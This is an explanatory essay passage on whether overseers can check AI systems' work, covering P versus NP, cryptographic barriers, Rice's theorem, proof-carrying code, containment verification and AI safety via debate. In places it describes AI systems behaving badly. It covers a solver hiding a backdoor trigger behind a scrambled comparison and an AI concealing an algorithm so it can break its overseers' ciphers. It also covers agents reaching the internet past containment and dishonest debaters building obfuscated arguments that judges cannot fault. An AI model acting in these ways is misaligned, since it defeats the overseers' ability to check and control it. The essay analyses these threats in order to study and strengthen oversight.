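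Root.cz reports that a day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI proved that the best possible method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic steps. The random check of a matrix product described earlier takes about n². So for this task, checking an answer is provably easier than finding it, without assuming that P ≠ NP. But the difference is modest. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, checking takes a tenth of the work of multiplying.

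### Barriers made of hard problems

The main evidence that a cryptographic scheme is hard to break is still that skilled people have tried and failed. Such evidence can quickly lose its value, as it did for a scheme called HAWK in July 2026.

Experts had spent two years reviewing HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge. On 28 July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. One of the prompts quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) included an instruction not to look for "low hanging fruit".

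Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. If a scheme was meant to withstand 2^128 steps (about 3 × 10^38), halving its strength leaves 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19). Ivezic reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery protected future users.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography that people already use. The companies said they had told the government and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Because access is restricted, outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

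Neither the HAWK attack nor the statement is evidence about P versus NP, since a cipher can fail because of its own weaknesses while 3-SAT stays hard. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not break any ciphers. Impagliazzo does not consider it a security threat, although extensions of it might one day require stronger encryption.

But a barrier meant to contain a superhuman system has to withstand an attacker more capable than anyone who has tested it. Two years of human review was evidently a poor guide to what Mythos Preview could do in 60 hours. Testing new schemes with the strongest models available gives designers better evidence than human review alone, but that evidence is still about existing attackers.

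### If P equals NP

Suppose somebody published a practical algorithm that solved every NP problem. It would give only yes-or-no answers, but a user could build complete solutions from them. To solve a satisfiable 3-SAT instance with 100 variables, the user asks whether some satisfying assignment makes the first variable true, then sets the variable to true or false according to the answer. Keeping that value fixed, the user does the same for the next variable, and has a full solution after 100 questions. The same procedure would recover a secret key one bit at a time, as long as there is a quick way to test whether a key is correct. Public-key encryption, digital signatures and nearly all other practical cryptography would fail.

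A few barriers would remain even if P = NP. The one-time pad, a cipher in which two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once, does not depend on hardness. An eavesdropper can't learn anything from the encrypted text except the message's length, because every message of that length fits it equally well. Undecidable problems would remain undecidable. Some games would also stay hard, including chess generalised to boards of any size, where finding the winner from an arbitrary position provably takes exponential time.

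Overseers would be able to confirm many universal claims that they now have to take on trust. To check that no tour of Sweden is shorter than Helsgaun's, an overseer would ask whether a shorter one exists and get the answer "no". A company could ask whether a program violates its written requirements within a million steps on any input of up to 1,000 bits. Both questions cover finitely many cases. Without the limits on steps and input length, the question about the program could be as hard as the halting problem.

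Overseers could also combine such questions. A hospital might want a rota that still works whichever ten of its 200 nurses fall ill. There are about 2 × 10^16 groups of ten, too many to check one by one, but the hospital could use the new algorithm to find out quickly whether any group breaks a given rota. Whether any rota passes this test would then also be an NP question, because each proposed rota could be checked quickly, and the hospital could use the algorithm to answer it.

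The hospital could even demand the alphabetically first rota that passes and confirm that no earlier one does, which would leave the solver no freedom to choose among valid rotas. But the algorithm would not help people specify requirements they can't express, or undo what a system did while it was working.

The result also depends on who has the algorithm. If an AI system found it and did not report it, the system could break ciphers that its overseers still trusted, and the overseers would gain nothing from the algorithm.

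P could also equal NP without anyone benefiting. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs every possible program in turn, gives shorter programs more time and checks each output. If P = NP, this procedure already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time whenever they exist. But if the shortest fast program were 1,000 bits long, it might receive only about one step in every 2^1,000, so the procedure would be useless in practice.

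### If P does not equal NP

A proof that P ≠ NP would change much less. Easy checks would stay easy, and because the theorem would concern only the worst inputs, it would not show that hard inputs are common or that anyone can find them. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds that researchers might turn out to be living in:

| World | What is true there | Ciphers that rely on hardness |
|---|---|---|
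| Algorithmica | Every NP problem has a fast algorithm | None |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but typical ones are easy | None |
| Pessiland | Typical instances of some problems are hard, but nobody can produce hard instances together with their answers | None |
| Minicrypt | People can produce hard instances together with their answers | Secret-key ciphers and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can also agree on a secret key while others listen | Public-key ciphers as well |

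A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out little more than Algorithmica. We could still live in Heuristica, where a machine could solve most of the problems it met. A proof that typical instances are hard would therefore matter much more to the claim that hardness limits AI. Adams's barriers need at least Minicrypt if their builders are to keep a key that opens them.

Fortnow has used the name "Optiland" for a more comfortable possibility, in which computers solve most of the NP problems that people care about but cryptography survives. An overseer in Optiland would have much of the help that P = NP would bring, and people could still keep secrets from machines. A November post on the blog of Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) was titled *Another Step Towards Optiland*.

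Machines could also hide faults from people. Suppose a solver delivers a program that works correctly except on one 256-bit input, which makes it hand over control of the computer. The program stores only a scrambled version of that input, scrambles whatever it receives, and checks whether the two match. In Minicrypt or Cryptomania, the scrambling can be strong enough that neither a reviewer nor an AI critic could feasibly work out which input triggers the fault, and random tests would almost certainly miss it. An overseer with a practical algorithm for NP problems could determine whether such an input exists and then find it bit by bit. Otherwise, the overseer would have to notice the suspicious comparison in the code and reject the program without seeing it fail.

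## Whether safety is the kind of thing that can be checked

Deciding whether a program contains a hidden trigger is very different from checking a factorization by multiplying the factors. Wentworth argues that thinking in terms of NP leads people to overlook this difference. By definition, NP includes only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so it is not evidence that checking is generally easier than doing.

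His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

### Asking for a proof

Wentworth's example compares two different tasks. The writer may pick any program, but the checker has to handle any program the writer might pick. In 3-SAT, the solver and checker both work on a formula someone else chose. If both must answer the same yes-or-no question, checking can't be harder than solving, because the checker could ignore the certificate and run the solver's algorithm.

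Something can be hard to check because the checker lacks information that its maker has. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but there is no known fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The check becomes easy if the person who multiplied the primes also supplies them. Similarly, the writer of a halting program can supply a proof that it halts, such as "the counter starts at 100, falls by one on each pass, and the loop ends at zero". An overseer who accepts only programs with such proofs never has to solve the halting problem.

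This means rejecting some programs that do halt. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's example imagined receiving a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts if it finds one. The overseer can return this program and ask for another without determining whether it halts.

Wentworth replied that asking again is less promising when the solver is an adversary looking for programs that fool both the checking procedure and the person who relies on it. His opponent answered that a second AI could point out the trick, and challenged Wentworth to produce a security flaw that stays hard to confirm even after someone has described it. Wentworth thought people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. He cited juries, which he considers very unreliable even though the lawyers on each side point out the other's mistakes. Another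 reader thought juries probably go wrong mainly for other reasons.

Nobody has settled this question, but it matters much less for formal proofs. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a small program can check every step. The dispute is about arguments in ordinary language, which people have to judge.

### One bad input

Another participant pointed out that finding and fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none remain. But people usually call a system safe only if it does nothing unacceptable in any situation it might meet, which is a universal claim.

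A program that takes a 64-bit input, the length of eight characters of plain text, has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. If the program does something dangerous on one of them, anyone who knows that input can prove the program unsafe by running it once. To prove it safe by testing, an overseer would have to try every input, which would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. A billion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding a single dangerous input.

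Some universal claims are still easy to check, because the program's structure guarantees them for every input. Suppose the last line of a drug pump's program replaces any dose above 10 millilitres with 10 millilitres. A reviewer who reads that line knows the program never orders more than 10 millilitres, whatever the 64 bits are. The reviewer doesn't need to understand how the rest of the program calculates the dose.

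The Swedish tour shows how much harder one kind of claim can be to establish than the other. Anyone with the map data could measure Helsgaun's route, but proving that no route was shorter took another fourteen months. Eurasia Review observes that the route stayed the same during that time and only the evidence about other routes changed.

An unfinished search for dangerous inputs gives much less reassurance than the unfinished proof that the tour was the shortest. Within a few months, the researchers knew that no route could be as much as 0.01% shorter, and few dispatchers would have waited for the full proof. A tester who has tried 99.99% of the inputs knows that few dangerous ones can remain, but a single one could cause a disaster, for example by opening every valve in a chemical plant.

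Claims about plans can be even harder to check. One example can settle whether a plan contains a hidden message, but whether a series of actions is the first half of an attempt to seize power depends on what the AI could do next, how people could respond, what it could do after that, and so on. Checking this is like working out who will win from a given position in Go, which may be harder than any problem in NP.

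### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that the undecidability of halting extends to nearly everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. Let φ_x be the function that program number x computes, and let P be the set of functions that count as safe. If P contains some computable functions but not all of them, then no algorithm can determine, for every x, whether φ_x belongs to P.

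The proof turns a safety checker into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose the only unsafe behaviour is to output the word DELETE.

1. Assume that some checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs DELETE.
2. Take any program M and any input w.
3. Write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on w without showing the result, and then outputs DELETE.
4. The new program outputs DELETE if and only if M halts on w.
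5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether M halts on w. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every M and w, so the checker can't exist.

The theorem applies only to a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program. A checker may instead be allowed to answer "don't know", and an overseer can treat that answer as a rejection. Many websites work this way. HTML, the language of web pages, can contain harmful code that is hard to spot, so these sites accept only a simpler formatting language and produce the HTML themselves. They reject much harmless HTML, but what they accept is easy to check.

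The theorem also does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains loops. A program without loops or recursion (calls to itself) always halts, so an overseer who accepts only such programs does not need a separate proof that they halt.

Real computers also have finite memory. A machine with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states, so if it receives no new input, it must either halt or return to an earlier state within 2^b steps. Running it for that many steps would show whether it halts. But 300 bits allow more than 10^90 states, so the obstacle for real machines is the amount of computation required, which Rice's theorem doesn't cover.

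### Impossibility results about AI

Three recent papers use theorems like these to argue that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. The theorems are mostly about what a checker can do when it must handle every possible system. An engineer who chooses a system partly because it is easy to check is in a better position.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) assumes an AI expressive enough to imitate any logical formula with m variables, and requires it to be safe on every input. Yao turns a formula into a policy, a rule for how the AI responds to its inputs. Each input assigns true or false to every variable, and the policy acts safely if the assignment makes the formula true and unsafely otherwise. The policy is therefore safe on every input if and only if the formula is true under every assignment. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem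 in coNP, so verifying safety is too. Tolerating an error rate below 2^-m doesn't help, because a single unsafe input among 2^m already exceeds it.

Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a powerful AI would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand that a policy be safe on every input. But the hardness in the theorem comes from a worst-case policy that encodes a difficult formula, and engineers don't have to build or accept such a policy.

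The theorem also covers less than Yao suggests. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion, and places this rate within the intractable region for complex systems. But 2^-m is about 0.93 in a billion with 30 variables and halves with each further variable, so the theorem doesn't apply to a tolerance of one in a billion for any system with 30 or more variables. Three billion random tests without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in a billion. However, random tests don't protect against someone who chooses the input, and an error rate of one in a billion may still be too high. Yao calculates that at this rate, a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days.

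Yao also claims that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters have measure zero, so a random setting would have no chance of being safe, but the proof contains an error. Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the parameters, and counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao then asserts that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always push the margin below ε. This is false for a network with a margin of 2ε, because continuity keeps the margin above ε for all sufficiently close parameter settings. A whole region of parameter settings is therefore safe.

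Yao ends with three options, one of which is to limit what AI systems can do so that verification stays feasible. The paper therefore does not rule out verifying bounded systems.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, assumes a system that can compute anything a computer can and may rewrite itself without restriction. The verifier must always be right, always reach a verdict and work quickly. Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier if the range of inputs is unlimited. For finite machines, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. So no verifier can settle every safety claim about all possible finite computers at once. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a verifier can check one fixed, finite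 system by going through its states, though in the worst case this takes an infeasible amount of work.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a safety property will survive the program's next rewrite of itself, and concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose that programs answer with whole numbers, that each rewrite adds one to every answer, and that a program is safe if it always answers and never answers 13. The theorem applies here, and a program that always answers 12 becomes unsafe after one rewrite. But a program that always answers 14 will answer 15 after one rewrite, 16 after the next, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet we can easily prove that it will never answer 13.

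The paper's result about testing is sound. If a verifier approves every program that behaves well on a finite set of test inputs, it will approve some program that behaves well on exactly those inputs and misbehaves on all others. But this does not apply to a verifier that reads the code or a proof about it. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only another general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, and that this supervisor would be just as hard to verify. A proof checker is an exception, because it can be a short program that never changes and still check proofs written by a system much more capable than itself.

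The third paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), states more carefully what the theorems cover. Großmann asks whether anyone can guarantee that a complex AI system will meet its target under open-ended conditions, and collects results that make a general method for doing so unlikely. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. For one kind of transformer, the design behind today's language models, verification is EXPSPACE-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time method whether or not P equals NP.

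Großmann acknowledges that these results concern the worst case and that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Chip design supports this. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) reports that by 2000 engineers routinely used automatic solvers to check chips, even though the general problem those solvers tackle is NP-complete.

Choosing simpler systems does less to avoid Großmann's argument about groups. In an experiment Großmann cites, organisations of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although all the models had received the same ethical training. So proving that each agent has a property may not prove that the group has it. Engineers can combine proofs about separate parts, but only if they also specify how the parts may affect each other.

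### Programs that come with proofs

In the late 1990s George Necula proposed a method called proof-carrying code, which lets people run programs from strangers:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read and change only its own block of memory.
2. The producer writes a program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's checker goes through the proof and confirms that it is valid and applies to this program.
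4. The recipient runs the program only if the check succeeds.

The claim that the program obeys the policy is universal, because it covers everything the program might do on any input. But the claim that there is a proof of this with at most a million lines is existential, and the proof is its certificate. The producer may spend years looking for the proof, but the recipient can check it quickly. If the proof would be too long to read, the recipient can sometimes question the producer instead.

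Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply this to powerful AI. They consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they would use the networks to discover useful methods and then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof. Special hardware would run only code that comes with a proof. People would still be responsible for the specification, with help from AI. AI would write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. One existing checker, for a system called Metamath, is only about 300 lines long, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

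Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only path to controllable AI. Kurt Gödel proved that every statement that holds in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers are finite, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a malicious superintelligence may well find. However, the only proof of a true safety property might be a list of 1.8 × 10^19 cases, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that there is a flaw. Even if there is one, an attacker may need as long to find it as the defender would need to rule it out. Their argument is a good reason to prefer systems with proofs, but it doesn't show that every other system will fail.

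Until recently, the main practical obstacle to formal verification was writing the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort behind seL4, a small verified operating-system core, as "gargantuan". AI has become much better at formal proof since they wrote, but verification is still rare in production systems, according to the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

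In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the software around a language model instead of the model itself. The software is PocketFlow, a small framework that turns the model's outputs into actions. They treat the model as completely unpredictable and assume only that each output is one of the types of action the framework recognises. They prove, in a programming language called Dafny, that the framework carries out only what its policy permits. AI agents helped to write the specification and the proof.

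Suppose the policy allows messages to only two addresses. Before sending a message, the framework checks that the requested address is one of the two, and the proof covers every address the model could request. The proof therefore holds regardless of the model's intelligence or goals. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because nobody has to predict the model's behaviour.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the AI can affect the outside world only through the verified framework, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Faults in the operating system or the hardware could break this assumption. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet by the kind of route that effect exclusivity rules out. The proof also doesn't cover whether a message to a permitted address is true.

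### A model of the world

Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They report that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. A proof that the missiles would launch only with the right code would have been valid but nearly useless, because it would have assumed that outsiders couldn't guess the code.

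*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design that makes such assumptions explicit. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification within the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

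For a drug pump, the specification might require the amount of the drug in a patient's blood to stay below a dangerous level. The world model would describe how quickly the body removes the drug, and the verifier would prove that the pump's doses never push the amount above that level. If the model leaves out patients with kidney disease, whose bodies remove the drug more slowly, the proof is still valid but the pump may poison them.

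Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this gives 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, and ε is hard to estimate for situations unlike any in the data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that a good record of predictions isn't enough, because errors elsewhere in the system, such as in its observations or memory, can also lead to unsafe decisions.

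Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if accurate world models were possible. This is true to some extent, but a safety proof needs a model that is accurate for everything the AI might do, while the AI can succeed with a model that is accurate only for the course of action it chooses. The AI's model might also be impossible for people to understand or audit.

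Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since people can examine and test explicit assumptions, but the assumptions may still be false, and Großmann considers a sufficiently accurate model infeasible in open environments. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. This seems harmless until someone discovers a pathogen that relies on a similar binding process. No model built before the discovery would have included the danger. Yampolskiy quotes a more extreme worry, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

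People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a range of possible human behaviour and requiring a proof that covers all of it. This avoids the need to predict what people will do, but if the range is wide, few actions can be proved safe. If pedestrians might step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car can guarantee that it won't hit them only if it hardly moves. If the range leaves out people who run into the road, the car can drive normally, but the guarantee no longer covers those people.

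*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and describes them as still "challenging to construct". The British research agency ARIA has funded work towards them since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

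The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI improved faster than he had expected, so it no longer seemed worth paying a dedicated team to develop specialised systems. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this to tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new director also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

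Its first application is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. This goal is much smaller than proving that an AI's actions will not harm anyone, but also much easier to specify. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly predicts that verification will secure a large share of vulnerable components without removing every risk.

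Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and audit. A firewall's specifications and assumptions concern which data may pass and how the hardware behaves, and engineers can test both. Those for an AI that advises a government would have to cover how officials, voters and other countries respond to its advice, which nobody knows how to model.

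## Whether questioning a solver lets an overseer check more

An overseer who can question the solver can sometimes confirm claims that have no known short proof. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful, untrusted prover and has only a small probability of accepting a false statement. The questions have to be unpredictable. If the solver could predict them, it could write down all its answers beforehand, and questioning it would be no better than reading a certificate.

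### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a network of points joined by links, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. For example, a ring of six points is not isomorphic to two separate triangles, although both graphs have six points and six links. A solver that claims two graphs are isomorphic can supply the renaming, which the overseer checks link by link. The opposite claim is universal, because it means that every possible renaming fails. There are 720 possible renamings for six points and about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20 points.

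Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs, or a polynomial-time algorithm to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) gives the best general method, which takes n^O(log n) steps for graphs with n points. That number grows faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n.

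Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to check the claim by asking questions, which they describe in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991). Each round goes like this:

1. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The overseer renames its points at random and shows the solver the scrambled graph.
3. The solver says which of the two graphs it came from.
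4. If the answer is wrong, the overseer rejects the claim.

If the graphs differ, a capable solver always answers correctly, since a scrambled ring is still a ring. If the claim is false, and both graphs are the same ring with different names, scrambling either one produces each possible version with the same probability. The scrambled graph then carries no information about the coin, so any solver, however capable, can only guess. It passes each round with probability 1/2, and 20 rounds in a row with probability 1 in 1,048,576.

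This bound holds against a solver with unlimited computing power and does not depend on unproved assumptions about hardness. But the coin must stay secret, because a solver that broke into the overseer's computer and could see the coin would pass every round.

### From one problem to all of PSPACE

This looked like a curiosity until late 1989. *Lecture Notes 22* lists discouraging results from 1987, then three breakthroughs within a month. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan showed that an overseer could check the value of a permanent by questioning several provers. On 13 December, he and three colleagues, including Lance Fortnow, showed that one prover was enough. On 26 December, Adi Shamir extended the method to a much larger class of problems.

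That class is PSPACE, which contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input length, however long it runs. It includes everything in NP and coNP, because an algorithm can try the possible certificates one at a time, reusing the same memory. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE.

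The method turns logic into arithmetic. Take again the two conditions "A is true, or B is true" and "B is false, or C is true", which four assignments satisfy. Suppose a solver claims that five do. The overseer writes 1 for true and 0 for false and forms the expression

f(A, B, C) = (A + B − AB)(1 − B + BC).

This equals 1 for every satisfying assignment and 0 for every other, so adding it up over all eight assignments gives the correct count. The questioning removes one variable at a time:

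1. The overseer asks for the sum over B and C, with A left as a variable. The true answer is 2A + 1, which gives 1 for A = 0 and 3 for A = 1, a total of 4. To support a total of 5, the solver has to send something else, such as 3A + 1.
2. The overseer picks a random number for A, say 10. The true sum is then 21, but the solver has committed itself to 31.
3. The overseer asks for the sum over C with A fixed at 10 and B left as a variable, picks a random number for B, and then does the same for C.
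4. With all three numbers fixed, the overseer computes f and compares it with the solver's last claim.

The overseer could miss the lie if it picked A = 0, where 2A + 1 and 3A + 1 are equal. But two different straight lines meet at most once, and the later steps allow only a few more coincidences. If the overseer calculates with remainders after division by the prime 1,000,003, and picks at random from all the possible remainders, the probability that it accepts a false count is below four in a million.

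With 100 variables, the overseer would ask about 100 such questions instead of trying 2^100 assignments. A count of zero means that no assignment works, so an overseer could confirm a solver's report that no rota meets the hospital's conditions, or that no shorter tour of Sweden exists, without needing a short certificate.

Two conditions limit how useful this method is in practice. First, the solver has to be able to answer the questions, and for 100 variables the first one asks for a sum over 2^99 assignments. Second, the overseer needs a formula that still makes sense when A is 10. A person can say whether a contract clause is fair, but not what follows if its fairness is 10. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that IP = PSPACE can fail once the calculation consults a black box, something that answers questions but whose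 workings nobody can write down. They treat human judgement as such a black box.

### Two solvers who argue

With a second solver, the overseer doesn't need a formula. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Each system tries to win, and one can win only if the other loses.

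"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to list every argument about every destination, and only has to judge the last statement once the other side has no answer to it. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate a single move in Go can watch two strong programs play to the end and count the score.

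The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They also prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if both sides play perfectly.

The proof uses the fact that a debate corresponds to a chain of "there is" and "for every" claims. If Alice makes one statement and the judge checks it, the debate covers NP. If Bob may reply, it also covers questions such as whether some rota still works whichever ten nurses fall ill. Alice names the rota, Bob names ten nurses, and the judge checks that one case. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Any PSPACE problem can be written as such a chain, with polynomially many turns and a quick check at the end.

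The judge has little to do even when a calculation is long. For example, suppose a calculation starts with 1 and each step multiplies by 3, adds 1 and keeps the last two digits. The first eight results are 4, 13, 40, 21, 64, 93, 80 and 41, but Alice claims that the eighth is 71.

1. Bob disputes this. Alice says that the value after step 4 is 21, which is correct, so Bob says that the error is in steps 5 to 8.
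2. Alice says that the value after step 6 is 63. Two more steps from 63 do lead to 71, so Bob says that the error is in steps 5 and 6.
3. Alice says that the value after step 5 is 64, which is correct, so Bob says that the error is in step 6.
4. The judge works out that 3 × 64 + 1 = 193, which leaves 93 and not 63. Bob wins.

Three exchanges reduced eight steps to one. A calculation with a million steps needs 20 exchanges, and one with 2^100 steps needs 100. If Alice had told the truth throughout, any step Bob disputed would have passed the check. The judge never needs a formula that accepts strange numbers, so the last step can also be a question that a person answers.

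*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if debates of polynomial length can decide a problem, the judge needs to read only about log n bits of what the debaters wrote, where n is the length of the question.

### Debaters with limited time

Bob won because he had done the calculation himself. If the calculation took 2^100 steps, he would still need to know the value halfway through, and no computer could reach it one step at a time. Irving and colleagues knew that their theorem doesn't account for this, and called the results from complexity theory "analogies only".

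Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed "doubly efficient" debates about calculations that take polynomial time. The honest debater must be able to win with little more work than the calculation itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge must do far less work. Debaters predict what people would say about each step, and the judge asks actual people.

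Their simplest version uses cross-examination, an idea from Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without hearing one another. Alice writes out the whole calculation, Bob picks out one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. The theorem assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. For a calculation of T steps with questions of length l, the debaters need O(T log T) steps and the judge O(l log T). The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. Without cross-examination, the judge's work also grows with the memory the calculation uses.

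People do not always give the same answer, so a second theorem treats each human answer as random, with a fixed probability of "yes". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. She has to estimate the probability that a person would agree the flaw exists, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people and rules for Alice only if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

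This theorem applies only if the result is not too sensitive to the individual answers. If the probability of every human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final "yes" must shift by less than K × δ, for some number K. The judge then needs a number of human judgements proportional to K², and the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, which repetition can raise. The constant of proportionality is large. With K = 1, the protocol rejects an estimate that seems to be off by 1/600 or more, and its formula requires about 20 million answers to one question to measure such a small error. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this number, but the theorem is no guide to how many judgements a debate would need in practice.

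Alice may also propose the solution herself and justify it. The debate is then about the calculation that checks her justification. So in principle, if people could confirm a solution by thinking about it for an extremely long time, they could also confirm it by judging a few steps of a debate.

Alice must still write out an argument whose every step a person could judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a calculation that is short for an AI system may become impossibly long when written out this way. Writing out only the disputed parts, as Alice did in the eight-step example, would take much less work, but Bob would then have to know which part to dispute.

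### Errors that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can exploit this. They had run debates between people about physics problems and found that a debater defending a wrong answer could often build an argument that both sides knew was flawed, although neither could say where the flaw was. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

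Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number that nobody has publicly factored. A fast test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can split the claim into two parts, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. One of these is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who could always point to the false half could find a factor by halving the range about 2,000 times.

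The judge can't reject every argument in which the opponent fails to find an error, because honest arguments may look the same as dishonest ones. In both cases, one debater defends a long argument and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. Checking individual steps is unlikely to distinguish them, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is also correct. If one step in a million is wrong, checking 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

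Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. Their physics examples are harder to dismiss, and Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct more. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would be true if the wrong answer were right but otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true, and then argues from it. After ten independent subclaims like this, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, so at least one is almost certainly false, even though each sounds reasonable.

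They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find any error, or so robust that only many errors could make its conclusion false. They also thought many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert's long experience may justify 90% confidence in a judgment, even if the expert can't break that confidence down into steps a layperson can check.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

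In prover-estimator debate, which researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can judge. If Alice was right about the direction, she gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimates are.

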